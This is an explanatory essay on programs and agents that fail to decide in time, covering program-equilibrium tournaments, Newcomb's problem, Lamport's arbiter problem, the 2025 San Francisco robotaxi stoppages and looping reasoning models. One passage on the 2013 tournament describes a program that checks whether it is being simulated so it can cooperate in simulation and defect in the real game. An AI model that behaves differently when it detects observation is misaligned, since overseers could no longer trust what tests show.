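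Random programs are useful for testing AI. The Universal Intelligence Measure, a proposed definition of intelligence, scores an agent by the reward it would earn across all environments a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can compute this score exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by generating random programs in a tiny language with eight basic instructions, plus one they add for random symbols. Each program acts as an environment, and in every cycle it reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, which gives simple environments their extra weight.

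Some of these programs never return an answer. Legg and Veness allow 1,000 steps per cycle and discard any program that ever exceeds this limit. They see little practical difference between a program that never halts and one that takes too long. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.

This is true for the puzzle solver because all its runs look for a solution to the same puzzle, and any solution will do. But in the intelligence test, each new draw produces a different environment, so discarding slow environments changes what the test measures from performance in all environments to performance in those that respond quickly.

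Leaving slow environments out of a test could change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A averages 50 points in both quick and slow environments, while agent B averages 52 in quick ones and 20 in slow ones. If a tenth of the environments are slow, A's overall average is 50 and B's is 48.8, but B ranks first if the test leaves out the slow ones.

The limit may also exclude some of the environments that most reward memory and planning. Legg and Veness let programs read a history of the agent's past actions, so rewards can depend on what the agent did earlier. Episodes in the test last up to 100,000 cycles, but a program that reads back through more than 1,000 actions in one cycle exceeds the limit and is excluded.

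Legg and Veness raised the limit and saw no measurable effect on the scores, which suggests that the bias was small for the agents they tested. Many of the discarded programs are probably endless loops, which define no environment and shouldn't count anyway. But the agents tested were fairly simple learning programs that may have done about equally badly in slow, complicated environments. A more capable agent might do well there, and the limit would then hide part of its advantage. Legg and Veness expect faster hardware to allow higher limits and more accurate scores.

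In the meantime, a tester could report how much the discarded programs might change the result. If an agent averages 60 points in the 90% of environments that the test keeps, its overall average must lie between 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 and 0.9 × 60 + 10 = 64. Including the slow environments could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents whose scores differ by only a few points.

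## Programs that decide by simulating each other

When two programs each try to predict what the other will do, the time one needs depends on the time the other takes. A program can therefore make its own problem harder by spending longer on it, which doesn't happen with a puzzle.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

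| Your choice | Your points if the opponent cooperates | Your points if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the opponent does. Two players who defect for this reason get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

In the program version, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. A player could submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each, and neither can gain by switching to another program. But if one of them renames a single variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. A more robust program would respond to what the opponent's program does, however its code is written, and the most direct way to find that out is to run the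 opponent's program.

### Why two simulations never finish

Suppose program A simulates its opponent, B, and copies B's choice. The simulated B needs an opponent too, so A gives it A's own code. If B works the same way, the simulated B starts a simulation of A, which starts another simulation of B, and so on. Each level waits for the one below it, and none ever returns a result. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the programs' rules, but the computation never selects either.

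A cycle check might catch the loop, but the program would still need an answer to give.

Giving both programs the same time limit doesn't help. If each has 10 seconds and B uses all of them, A has to run B for 10 seconds to get B's answer. A has already spent a moment starting the simulation, so A's time runs out just before the answer arrives. Raising both limits to an hour doesn't help if B uses the whole hour.

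Each program could instead stop its simulation after 9 seconds and defect. The simulated B started slightly later than A, so it is still waiting when A's timer expires, and A defects. B defects for the same reason. Each gets 1 point, even though either would have cooperated with a program that cooperated.

With unequal timers, the program with the longer timer gets an answer. If B times out after 4 seconds and A after 9, A's simulation of B returns B's fallback action, which A copies. If that action is to cooperate, both get 3 points. But anyone who knows about B's timer can submit a program that sleeps for 5 seconds and then defects. B times out and cooperates, so the other program gets 4 points and B gets none.

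### The 2013 tournament

AlexMennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) describes a contest of this kind, held that year, in which users of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs. Each program played each of the others once and had 10 seconds to choose. If a program gave no valid answer, it got the points it would have earned by cooperating, and its opponent got the points it would have earned if the program had defected. For example, when a program stalled against a defector, it got 0 points and the defector got 1. The organiser chose this scoring to prevent anyone from gaining by stalling or by making an opponent stall.

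To simulate an opponent properly, a program had to pass its own source code to the simulated opponent. The tournament didn't give programs their own code, so entrants had to write programs that could reproduce it. A commenter who went through the entries found four long programs, all using separate threads, which are the usual way to put a time limit on a simulation in that language.

The tournament's top three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points. Luck played a large part, since three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. Another commenter therefore ran the tournament 100 more times.

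| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with programs that always cooperate; otherwise slept for 9 seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Simulated opponents, but defected in every original match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated opponents to a limited depth | 34 | 34.37 |
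| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Quinn added the sleep to catch programs that simulated their opponents more than once. Two simulations of Quinn's program took at least 18 seconds, so a rival without its own timer ran out of time. Quinn expected such rivals to defect anyway, which would have given both sides 1 point. When they timed out instead, Quinn still got 1 point and they got 0. Under the scoring rule, stalling an opponent earned no extra points, but lowering a competitor's score also helps in a tournament.

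The sleep probably wasn't the main reason for Quinn's high average, because selbram's constant defector did almost as well without sleeping. The sleep may even have lowered Quinn's score. HonoreDB's program timed out against Quinn's program but cooperated with selbram's defector, so it might have cooperated with a faster version of Quinn's program.

The results don't show that simulation is a bad strategy, because four of the 21 programs chose at random, which a simulation can't predict, and some simulators were faulty. The one by nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated a program that used a standard command for running code, because the simulated command worked slightly differently from the real one. selbram had expected many more programs that copied their opponents, and a lot of mutual cooperation.

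### Exploiting a known depth

A program can also avoid the regress by counting levels. A mimic of rank 0 cooperates without simulating anything. A mimic of rank 1 copies what the opponent does against rank 0, a mimic of rank 2 copies what the opponent does against rank 1, and so on. The rank falls by one at each level, so the computation always ends if the opponent's does.

But a programmer who knows that the mimic has rank 2 can write a rival that cooperates with rank 1 and defects against rank 2. The mimic simulates the rival against rank 1, where the rival cooperates, so the mimic cooperates too. The rival then defects and gets 4 points, while the mimic gets 0. The same trick works for any rank the programmer knows in advance.

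Some mimics also gave the simulated opponent a slightly different version of their own code. BloodyShrimp's program checked whether the length of the opponent's code changed, since this could reveal whether it was in the real game or a simulation. A program that can tell the difference can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Stopping at a random depth

A rival can't prepare for a particular simulation depth if the mimic chooses the depth at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. The LessWrong user solipsist had described such a mimic at the time of the tournament.

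When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The chain goes past *n* levels only if all *n* of them chose to simulate, which has probability (1 − ε)^*n*. As *n* grows, this probability shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Counting the real program as the first level, the average number of levels is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

because each term is the chance that the next level is needed. The deepest level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate.

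With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 levels, and about 1 run in 100 needs more than 44. If each level took 0.2 seconds, a 10-second limit would allow 50 levels and stop about 0.5% of runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that the program may run for a long time. A larger ε shortens the average run but raises the average score of a program that always defects. Such a program gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating earns 3 points, so defecting gives no advantage as long as ε is at most 2/3. If defecting against a cooperator earned 21 points instead of 4, ε could be at most 0.1, and the program would need at least 10 levels on average.

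These results assume that the opponent halts. Against a program that loops forever, the mimic also runs forever whenever it simulates. Oesterheld assumes either that all programs halt or that the rules treat an endless run as a default choice, such as defection. A referee needs a timer to enforce that default, and a program like Quinn's can exploit the timer.

With three players, each simulation must predict two opponents, so it starts 2 × (1 − ε) new simulations on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, and the tenth generation averages about 357 simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including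 itself, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the list. Every simulated program therefore has a lower count, so all the branches end.

The total work can still be large. If three players start with a count of *T* and follow the published procedure literally, each runs 4^*T* − 1 simulations. That is 1,023 simulations for a count of 5 and more than a million for a count of 10. With ε = 0.1, the count is 10 or higher about 35% of the time. Many of these simulations are repeats, so a practical version would have to store and reuse their results.

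### Searching for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, and otherwise defect. Two copies of such a program cooperate with each other. Each has to prove that the other will find a proof, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this doesn't lead to the same regress.

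By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *P* has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. The system can carry out this argument, so by the theorem it can prove *P*. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

An unlimited search for a proof may never end. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two copies of a program can limit their proof searches to a fixed length, such as a million characters, and still cooperate. This relies on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The limit has to be long enough to fit the proof, but both programs can use the same limit. The proof only has to show that the opponent's search will find a short enough proof if one exists, whereas a simulation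 has to repeat the opponent's whole computation.

A search with a limit always ends, but it may take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are 50^1,000,000 texts of a million characters, and no computer could check them all. A usable program would need a clever way to search or a proof supplied by its opponent. One commenter on the 2013 results suggested submitting each program with proofs about its own behaviour, which the tournament software would check.

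The two approaches require different things of the opponent. Oesterheld's mimic can treat the opponent as a black box, even if it is a large neural network, but the mimic has to be able to run it to the end, and the opponent has to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. The mimic also needs random numbers that the opponent can't predict. Otherwise the opponent could defect exactly when the mimic was going to cooperate immediately. A proof-searching program doesn't have to run its opponent, but it has to be able to reason about the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, in which case the proof-searching program defects even if the network would have cooperated.

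Oesterheld also proved that the two kinds of program cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the mimic cooperates, the proof-searcher cooperates, and so does the mimic, whether it acts at once or copies the proof-searcher's move. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. The argument ignores running times. In practice, the mimic usually has to run the proof-searcher's entire search, so it needs a longer time limit than its opponent.

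### The limits of prediction

Even a cleverer predictor can't always avoid such delays. Lloyd argues that any method that predicts every program with a given time limit must sometimes take longer than that limit. Lloyd extends the argument to a program that answers questions about its own future decisions. Such a program can't always answer within the time it has for the decision itself.

If the programs are limited to *T* steps, a program allowed time proportional to *T*² can compute the answers that the proof shows they cannot. A predictor that is sufficiently faster than its opponent can therefore wait for the opponent's answer.

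Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it covers only fully general methods. A less general method can take less effort. In one of Lloyd's own examples, his wife always knew what he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where for years he studied the menu and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos.

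### A fallback for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable Predictor expected the player to take only Box B, and nothing otherwise.

In *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, Slimepriestess (2022) imagines a player, Marion, who predicts as well as the Predictor. She takes both boxes if she predicts that Box B is full, and only Box B if she predicts that it is empty. But if she is going to take both, the Predictor leaves Box B empty, so she takes only Box B. The Predictor therefore fills it, so she takes both, and the reasoning never ends.

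Marion's case is worse than the two mimics' because no pair of choices is consistent. Stopping at a random depth would end the regress, but her choice would depend on whether the number of levels was odd or even. If she and the Predictor each stopped at their own random depth with a small ε, she would take both boxes about half the time and Box B would be full about half the time, so she would get about $500,500 on average.

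Slimepriestess instead gives Marion a fallback: if her reasoning doesn't halt, she takes only Box B. The Predictor foresees this and fills the box, so she gets $1,000,000.

In the comments, Anon User objected that Marion can't generally know whether her reasoning is endless or just very long, although a timeout can approximate the test. Gunnar Zarncke replied that she only needs to know whether her reasoning will halt in the time she has. This makes the rule workable, but the result depends on who has more time. If the Predictor has much more than Marion, it can simulate her until her timer expires and see what she does then. But if Marion has 10 seconds, and the Predictor gives up after 5 and fills Box B by default, she can simulate the Predictor to the end, see that the box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000.

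Another commenter, Multicore, replaced the simulations with searches for proofs. Marion takes both boxes if she can prove that Box B is full, and otherwise takes only Box B. The Predictor fills Box B only if it can prove that she will take only Box B. Multicore thought that neither would find a proof, which is right if both search without limit in the same consistent system. The Predictor would have to prove that Marion has no proof that Box B is full. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system can't prove that any statement lacks a proof in it. So the Predictor leaves Box B empty, and Marion takes only that box and gets nothing. Multicore suggested that she would get the million if the Predictor could use a stronger system than hers.

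Anon User also asked how Marion finds the best fallback, since choosing it seems to require having solved the problem already. Nobody in the thread answered this. Slimepriestess told another commenter that Marion first checks whether she can outwit the Predictor, and settles for the million when she can't. But against a Predictor she can't outwit, a player who took only Box B without this reasoning would get the same million.

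To choose the fallback, Marion has to compare taking only Box B with taking both, which is the original problem again. People who favour taking both boxes argue that the contents are already fixed when the player chooses. On that view, a player whose reasoning stalls in front of the boxes should take both. The argument doesn't apply to a designer who sets the fallback before the Predictor reads the program, because the designer's choice affects whether Box B is full. A fallback of Box B alone would earn $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for both boxes.

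## Drivers and driverless cars that must decide in time

A driver stops at a railway crossing without gates while a train approaches. She can still safely cross ahead of the train or wait for it to pass. But if she starts to cross and then hesitates, the train may hit her. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argues that no driver, however careful, can be certain of avoiding such a collision.

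Card-game programs and puzzle solvers freeze because their computations are very long or endless. "Buridan's Principle", a paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a freeze that can happen with only two options and almost nothing to compute. The title comes from a story, associated with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one.

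According to Buridan's principle, no mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous quantity. A discrete decision is a choice between separate options, such as crossing the tracks or waiting. A continuous quantity, such as the time until a train arrives, can take any value within a range.

### From two safe choices to a crash

Suppose the track lies between 5 and 8 metres past the stop sign. The argument relates the time the driver reaches the sign to the car's position when the train arrives.

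1. The car's position depends continuously on when the driver reached the sign. If she had got there a tiny bit later, the car would be in a slightly different place when the train arrives.
2. If she reached the sign a minute before the train, she has crossed by the time it arrives and is, say, 300 metres past the sign.
3. If she reaches the sign just as the train arrives, she is at 0 metres and waits.
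4. A quantity that changes continuously from 300 to 0 takes every value in between.

For some arrival times, the car is therefore on the track, between 5 and 8 metres past the sign, when the train arrives. Because the track has a width, there is a range of such times.

A strict rule doesn't avoid this. If the driver crosses only when the train is at least ten seconds away, she should go at 10.001 seconds and stay at 9.999. But her eyes and brain have to compare the real time with ten seconds, and the closer the two are, the longer that can take. Meanwhile her foot may move from the brake to the accelerator and back. Lamport thinks most people have felt a milder form of this indecision when a traffic light turned yellow.

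Nobody knows how often such indecision causes accidents. Lamport says only that the probability is very small, which could mean once a year or once in an eon. Accident investigators who have never heard of the principle are unlikely to look for it. Lamport also found two psychological models in which the time to choose grows without limit as the options become evenly balanced, but the curves that psychologists drew through their measurements levelled off at a maximum.

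### Why a timer does not settle it

The driver could adopt a rule to stay where she is if she has not decided within two seconds. Lamport replies that this only pushes the decision back one level, because she now has to decide whether she has decided. A machine's timer has the same problem. An answer's arrival time is continuous, but the timer has to select either the answer or the fallback. If the answer arrives almost exactly at the deadline, that selection can itself take too long. A second timer monitoring the first would have the same problem.

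In a later note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport criticises a newspaper proposal to settle very close elections by coin toss. If the toss applied to margins of up to 500 votes, the candidates would fight over whether the margin was 500 or 501. The principle doesn't strictly apply here, because votes come in whole numbers, but the problem is similar.

Computers face the problem whenever they handle an interrupt. A device signals an interrupt by raising the voltage on a wire from 0 to 5 volts, and the processor reads the wire before each instruction. If it reads the wire while the voltage is rising, it may get 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as a 0 and others as a 1. In the delivery robot, one circuit might then start the planned route while another starts the fallback. It makes little difference whether the processor responds now or one instruction later, as long as all its circuits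 read the voltage the same way.

A circuit that makes such a choice is called an arbiter, and engineers know this as the arbiter problem. For years many of them did not believe the problem existed, because they thought their circuits could only produce zeros and ones.

### How circuits make indecision rare

An undecided circuit usually settles very quickly, and the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Engineers estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF) with the formula

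MTBF = e^(*t*/τ) / (*w* × *f* × *d*).

Here *t* is the time the circuit has to settle, and τ describes how fast it settles. The processor reads the signal *f* times a second, and the signal changes *d* times a second. If a change falls within a short window of length *w* around a reading, the circuit starts undecided.

Suppose a processor reads a signal a billion times a second, the signal changes ten million times a second, and the window lasts 0.02 nanoseconds. Then 2% of the changes fall within a window, so the circuit starts out undecided 200,000 times a second. If τ is also 0.02 nanoseconds and the circuit has 0.5 nanoseconds to settle, the chance that it fails to settle in time is e^(−25), or about 1 in 72 billion. The processor therefore fails about once every four days. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason.

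Giving the signal one more nanosecond to settle raises the mean time between failures to about 6 × 10^19 years, more than four billion times the age of the universe. Designers can gain this time by storing the signal and acting on it one clock cycle later, which slightly delays the processor's response to every interrupt.

The formula assumes that the signal changes at times unrelated to the readings. Lamport notes that a test circuit can search for the moments that cause indecision and keep an arbiter undecided for milliseconds, when it normally decides within a microsecond. An average failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee protection against someone who controls the timing.

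A processor could also wait as long as the arbiter needs before it starts the next instruction. With good circuits the average wait would be short. But if a faulty component lost the one pulse that signals the decision, the computer would hang, which is one reason most processors follow a steady clock instead.

### Randomness, continuity and human indecision

Lamport argues that a little randomness does not prevent indecision. Tiny vibrations stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but the ball can still balance there by accident. If it starts in a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to knock it off.

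The driver could avoid the problem by tossing a coin without looking at the train, but then she would sometimes drive in front of it. She could also resolve to always wait for the next train, which would be safe but might take an hour.

Lamport describes a quantum device that can fail to decide by a deadline, although quantum mechanics seems more promising because some measurements have only two possible results. The device uses an electron's spin, which always turns out to be up or down when measured. It sends the electron through magnets, which steer it towards one of two detectors. To get a result by the deadline, the device has to release the electron from a limited region of space. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the electron's speed is then uncertain, and there is a small chance that it moves too fast for the magnets to deflect it enough and passes between the detectors. Lamport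 admits that he has no general argument that every quantum device would fail.

Lamport's principle also assumes continuity. Physicists generally expect a meaningful theory to be continuous, but no experiment can confirm continuity, because every measurement has limited precision. Experiments also can't show that a decision has no maximum time, because a circuit that has not decided within a week might still always decide within a year. In practice, the principle supports only the weaker conclusion that a decision may occasionally take far longer than expected. James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda showed in 1991 that this can happen in circuits even without assuming continuity.

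The mathematics applies to people too if their behaviour depends continuously on what they see and hear. Suppose a listener has only a short time to decide whether a speaker said "fifteen" or "fifty". A sound engineer could turn one recording into the other in tiny steps. The listener's response is clearly "fifteen" at one end and clearly "fifty" at the other. If each tiny change in the sound changes her response only slightly, then for some recordings in between she has not yet decided when her time runs out.

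This may affect whom we can blame. A driver who fails to brake may have been stuck between braking and swerving, so failing to act might sometimes be excusable in a way that swerving, which requires a decision, is not. But we can't tell from the mathematics whether people get stuck once in a thousand decisions or once in a trillion, so it gives little support to the excuse in any particular case. A driver can also make indecision less dangerous by slowing down early.

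Lamport illustrates this with a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who keeps her speed has to choose left or right before she reaches it, and from some starting positions she will hit it. If she instead brakes harder the more directly she is heading for the tree, she can always stop in front of it. She might then sit there for a long time, though this is much less likely than a crash at full speed. Stopping works because the tree doesn't move, but it would be fatal on a railway track with a train approaching.

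### The dark traffic lights of San Francisco

According to Fortune (2025), developers generally program driverless cars to stop when the software is unsure what to do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless cars that stopped in this way blocked streets across the city.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that a car waits until a worker has dealt with its request. The cars' fallback was to stand still, apparently for as long as the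 wait lasted. The company described no limit on this wait, unlike the frame limits that StarCraft bots have to meet.

The lights began to fail at noon, and for the first few hours the cars coped. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Replies slowed down, and some cars waited at dark intersections until one arrived. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 140 a minute. Few cars would wait long at 100 requests a minute, but at 200 the queue would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes. Such a system works as long as cars need help at unrelated times, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at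 once.

The request for confirmation resembles the driver's rule that she stays put if she can't decide. The car had to choose between going and asking instead of between going and waiting, and asking started another decision with no deadline. There is no sign that Buridan's principle caused the stoppages, since a circuit stuck between two voltages would not explain a queue of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blamed the backlog, but a car without a connection would get no reply however many operators were on duty.

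According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, but the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports the figure as nearly 1,600 frozen cars. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more.

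*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city counted at least four incidents in which emergency workers had to move cars, twice Waymo's figure. It acknowledged that its records could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

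Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling new trips did not clear the cars already in the streets.

### A limit on waiting for help

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Suppose they prevent one crash per 100,000 requests. For each crash avoided, the cars wait about 139 hours if each reply takes 5 seconds, but more than 8,300 hours if each takes 5 minutes, and the drivers stuck behind them wait too. A precaution that is worthwhile on an ordinary day can therefore do more harm than good in a large emergency.

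A car could wait for confirmation until a cutoff of, say, 30 seconds, then either treat the intersection as a four-way stop without it or look for somewhere to pull over. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that going ahead would be safe, because cars presumably ask for help at the more confusing intersections and may do worse there without it than they do elsewhere. Pulling over avoids that risk but requires a free space at the kerb and a safe way to reach it.

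Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. By the end of January 2026, it could mark a region as blacked out, giving cars there more information so they are less likely to need confirmation. It had also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff could respond sooner. This alert also needs a threshold, because Waymo may suspend rides over a minor fault if it goes off too easily, and the streets may already be blocked if it goes off too late.

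At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that the company had introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. A state law required robotaxi companies to provide, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds. That limit does not apply to requests from the cars.

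These changes deal best with another power cut, but other events can still stop many cars at once. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymos blocked intersections after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. By late 2026, the city was using virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which cites Fast Company's review of city documents. These boundaries can prevent a jam at a planned event, but they can't be drawn in advance for an unexpected one, such as an earthquake.

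### Where a car can safely stop

Waymo can't simply program its cars to keep going, because they may drive into floodwater. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. That November, Waymos in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service there. Stopping protects passengers from deep water, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance, and if the whole fleet stops, the ambulance may have no other route.

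Stopping on a fast road can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a San Francisco freeway, where it was not qualified to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth tried and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Continuing slowly to the next exit might have been safer than stopping.

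A driverless car's software has to account for where the car will stop and how long it may have to stay there. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If an intersection is 60 metres ahead, the software has just under three seconds to decide whether to enter. After that, braking may leave the car in the middle of the intersection. The cutoff should be earlier still, to allow for wet roads and brake delays.

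Stopping at the edge of the intersection gives the software more time, but not unlimited time, because the car blocks the lane. A second cutoff could make the car pull over if the software still hasn't decided. If the car can't pull over, the company needs to send someone before an ambulance has to get through, which is hard to do for hundreds of cars at once.

A driverless car has less room for error on railway tracks. San Diego's transit agency warned the state that stalled Waymos could block its trolley lines. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set this objection aside in August because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads. The commission approved Waymo's plan to carry passengers in more parts of California after asking how the company would protect people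 during major disruptions.

In November, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego as the gates came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, relaying a local television report, says the car's two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through the lowered gate. Nobody was hurt. The transit agency began investigating why the car had stopped there, and Waymo did not answer questions about it.

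Once a car is on the tracks, breaking a gate is much better than waiting for help. It is safer still to check that there is enough room on the far side before entering the crossing. If there isn't, or if the software can't tell in time, the car can wait before the tracks, where a long delay does much less harm.

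## Language models that reason for too long

A reasoning language model works through a problem in writing before it answers. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the question and the text so far. The software then picks a token and adds it to the text. One token is a marker that ends the reasoning. Once the software picks it, the model writes its answer, and another marker ends the answer.

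The first marker might never come. If it had at least a 1% chance at every step, it would come sooner or later, just as the programs that stopped simulating at a random depth always finished. But its chance can fall almost to zero and stay there. Developers therefore set a token budget, a cap on how many tokens the model may produce. Even without one, the model eventually fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

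A model that has written the same sentence forty times may still move on and finish, so repetition doesn't prove that it will never stop. Each token depends on all the text so far, and that text gets longer with every repetition, so the computation never returns to exactly the same state.

### How often models get stuck

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one, which is known as greedy decoding. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same string of 30 units of text at least 20 times.

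Every model looped at low temperature. The looping rate was 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 37% for one with 32 billion from the same family. Harder problems caused more loops. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped with greedy decoding on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They ran open models with some randomness and commercial ones at their default settings.

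| Model | Loops on AIME 2025 | Loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0% | 4.7% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A developer who tested the two commercial models only on AIME would have seen no loops.

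Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Both may be right, since the table shows the looping rate falling steadily with size in the DeepSeek family but hardly changing in Qwen3. DeepSeek made the first three models by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on text from a larger "teacher", and a bigger student may copy its teacher better.

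A model can also run out of tokens without repeating itself word for word. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 200 older AIME problems, using greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 113 problems, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. It was still reasoning when it reached the limit on the other 87, and only 11.5% of its answers to those were correct.

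The preprint says that these 87 runs never end, but they were cut off at 10,000 tokens, and some might have finished by 12,000. It also estimates that they waste about 40% of the computation, but that is roughly their share of the runs. Each used more than twice as many tokens as a finished run, so together they used about 65% of the tokens.

### Why a model repeats itself

Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, but its teacher, QwQ-32B, did so in about 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often.

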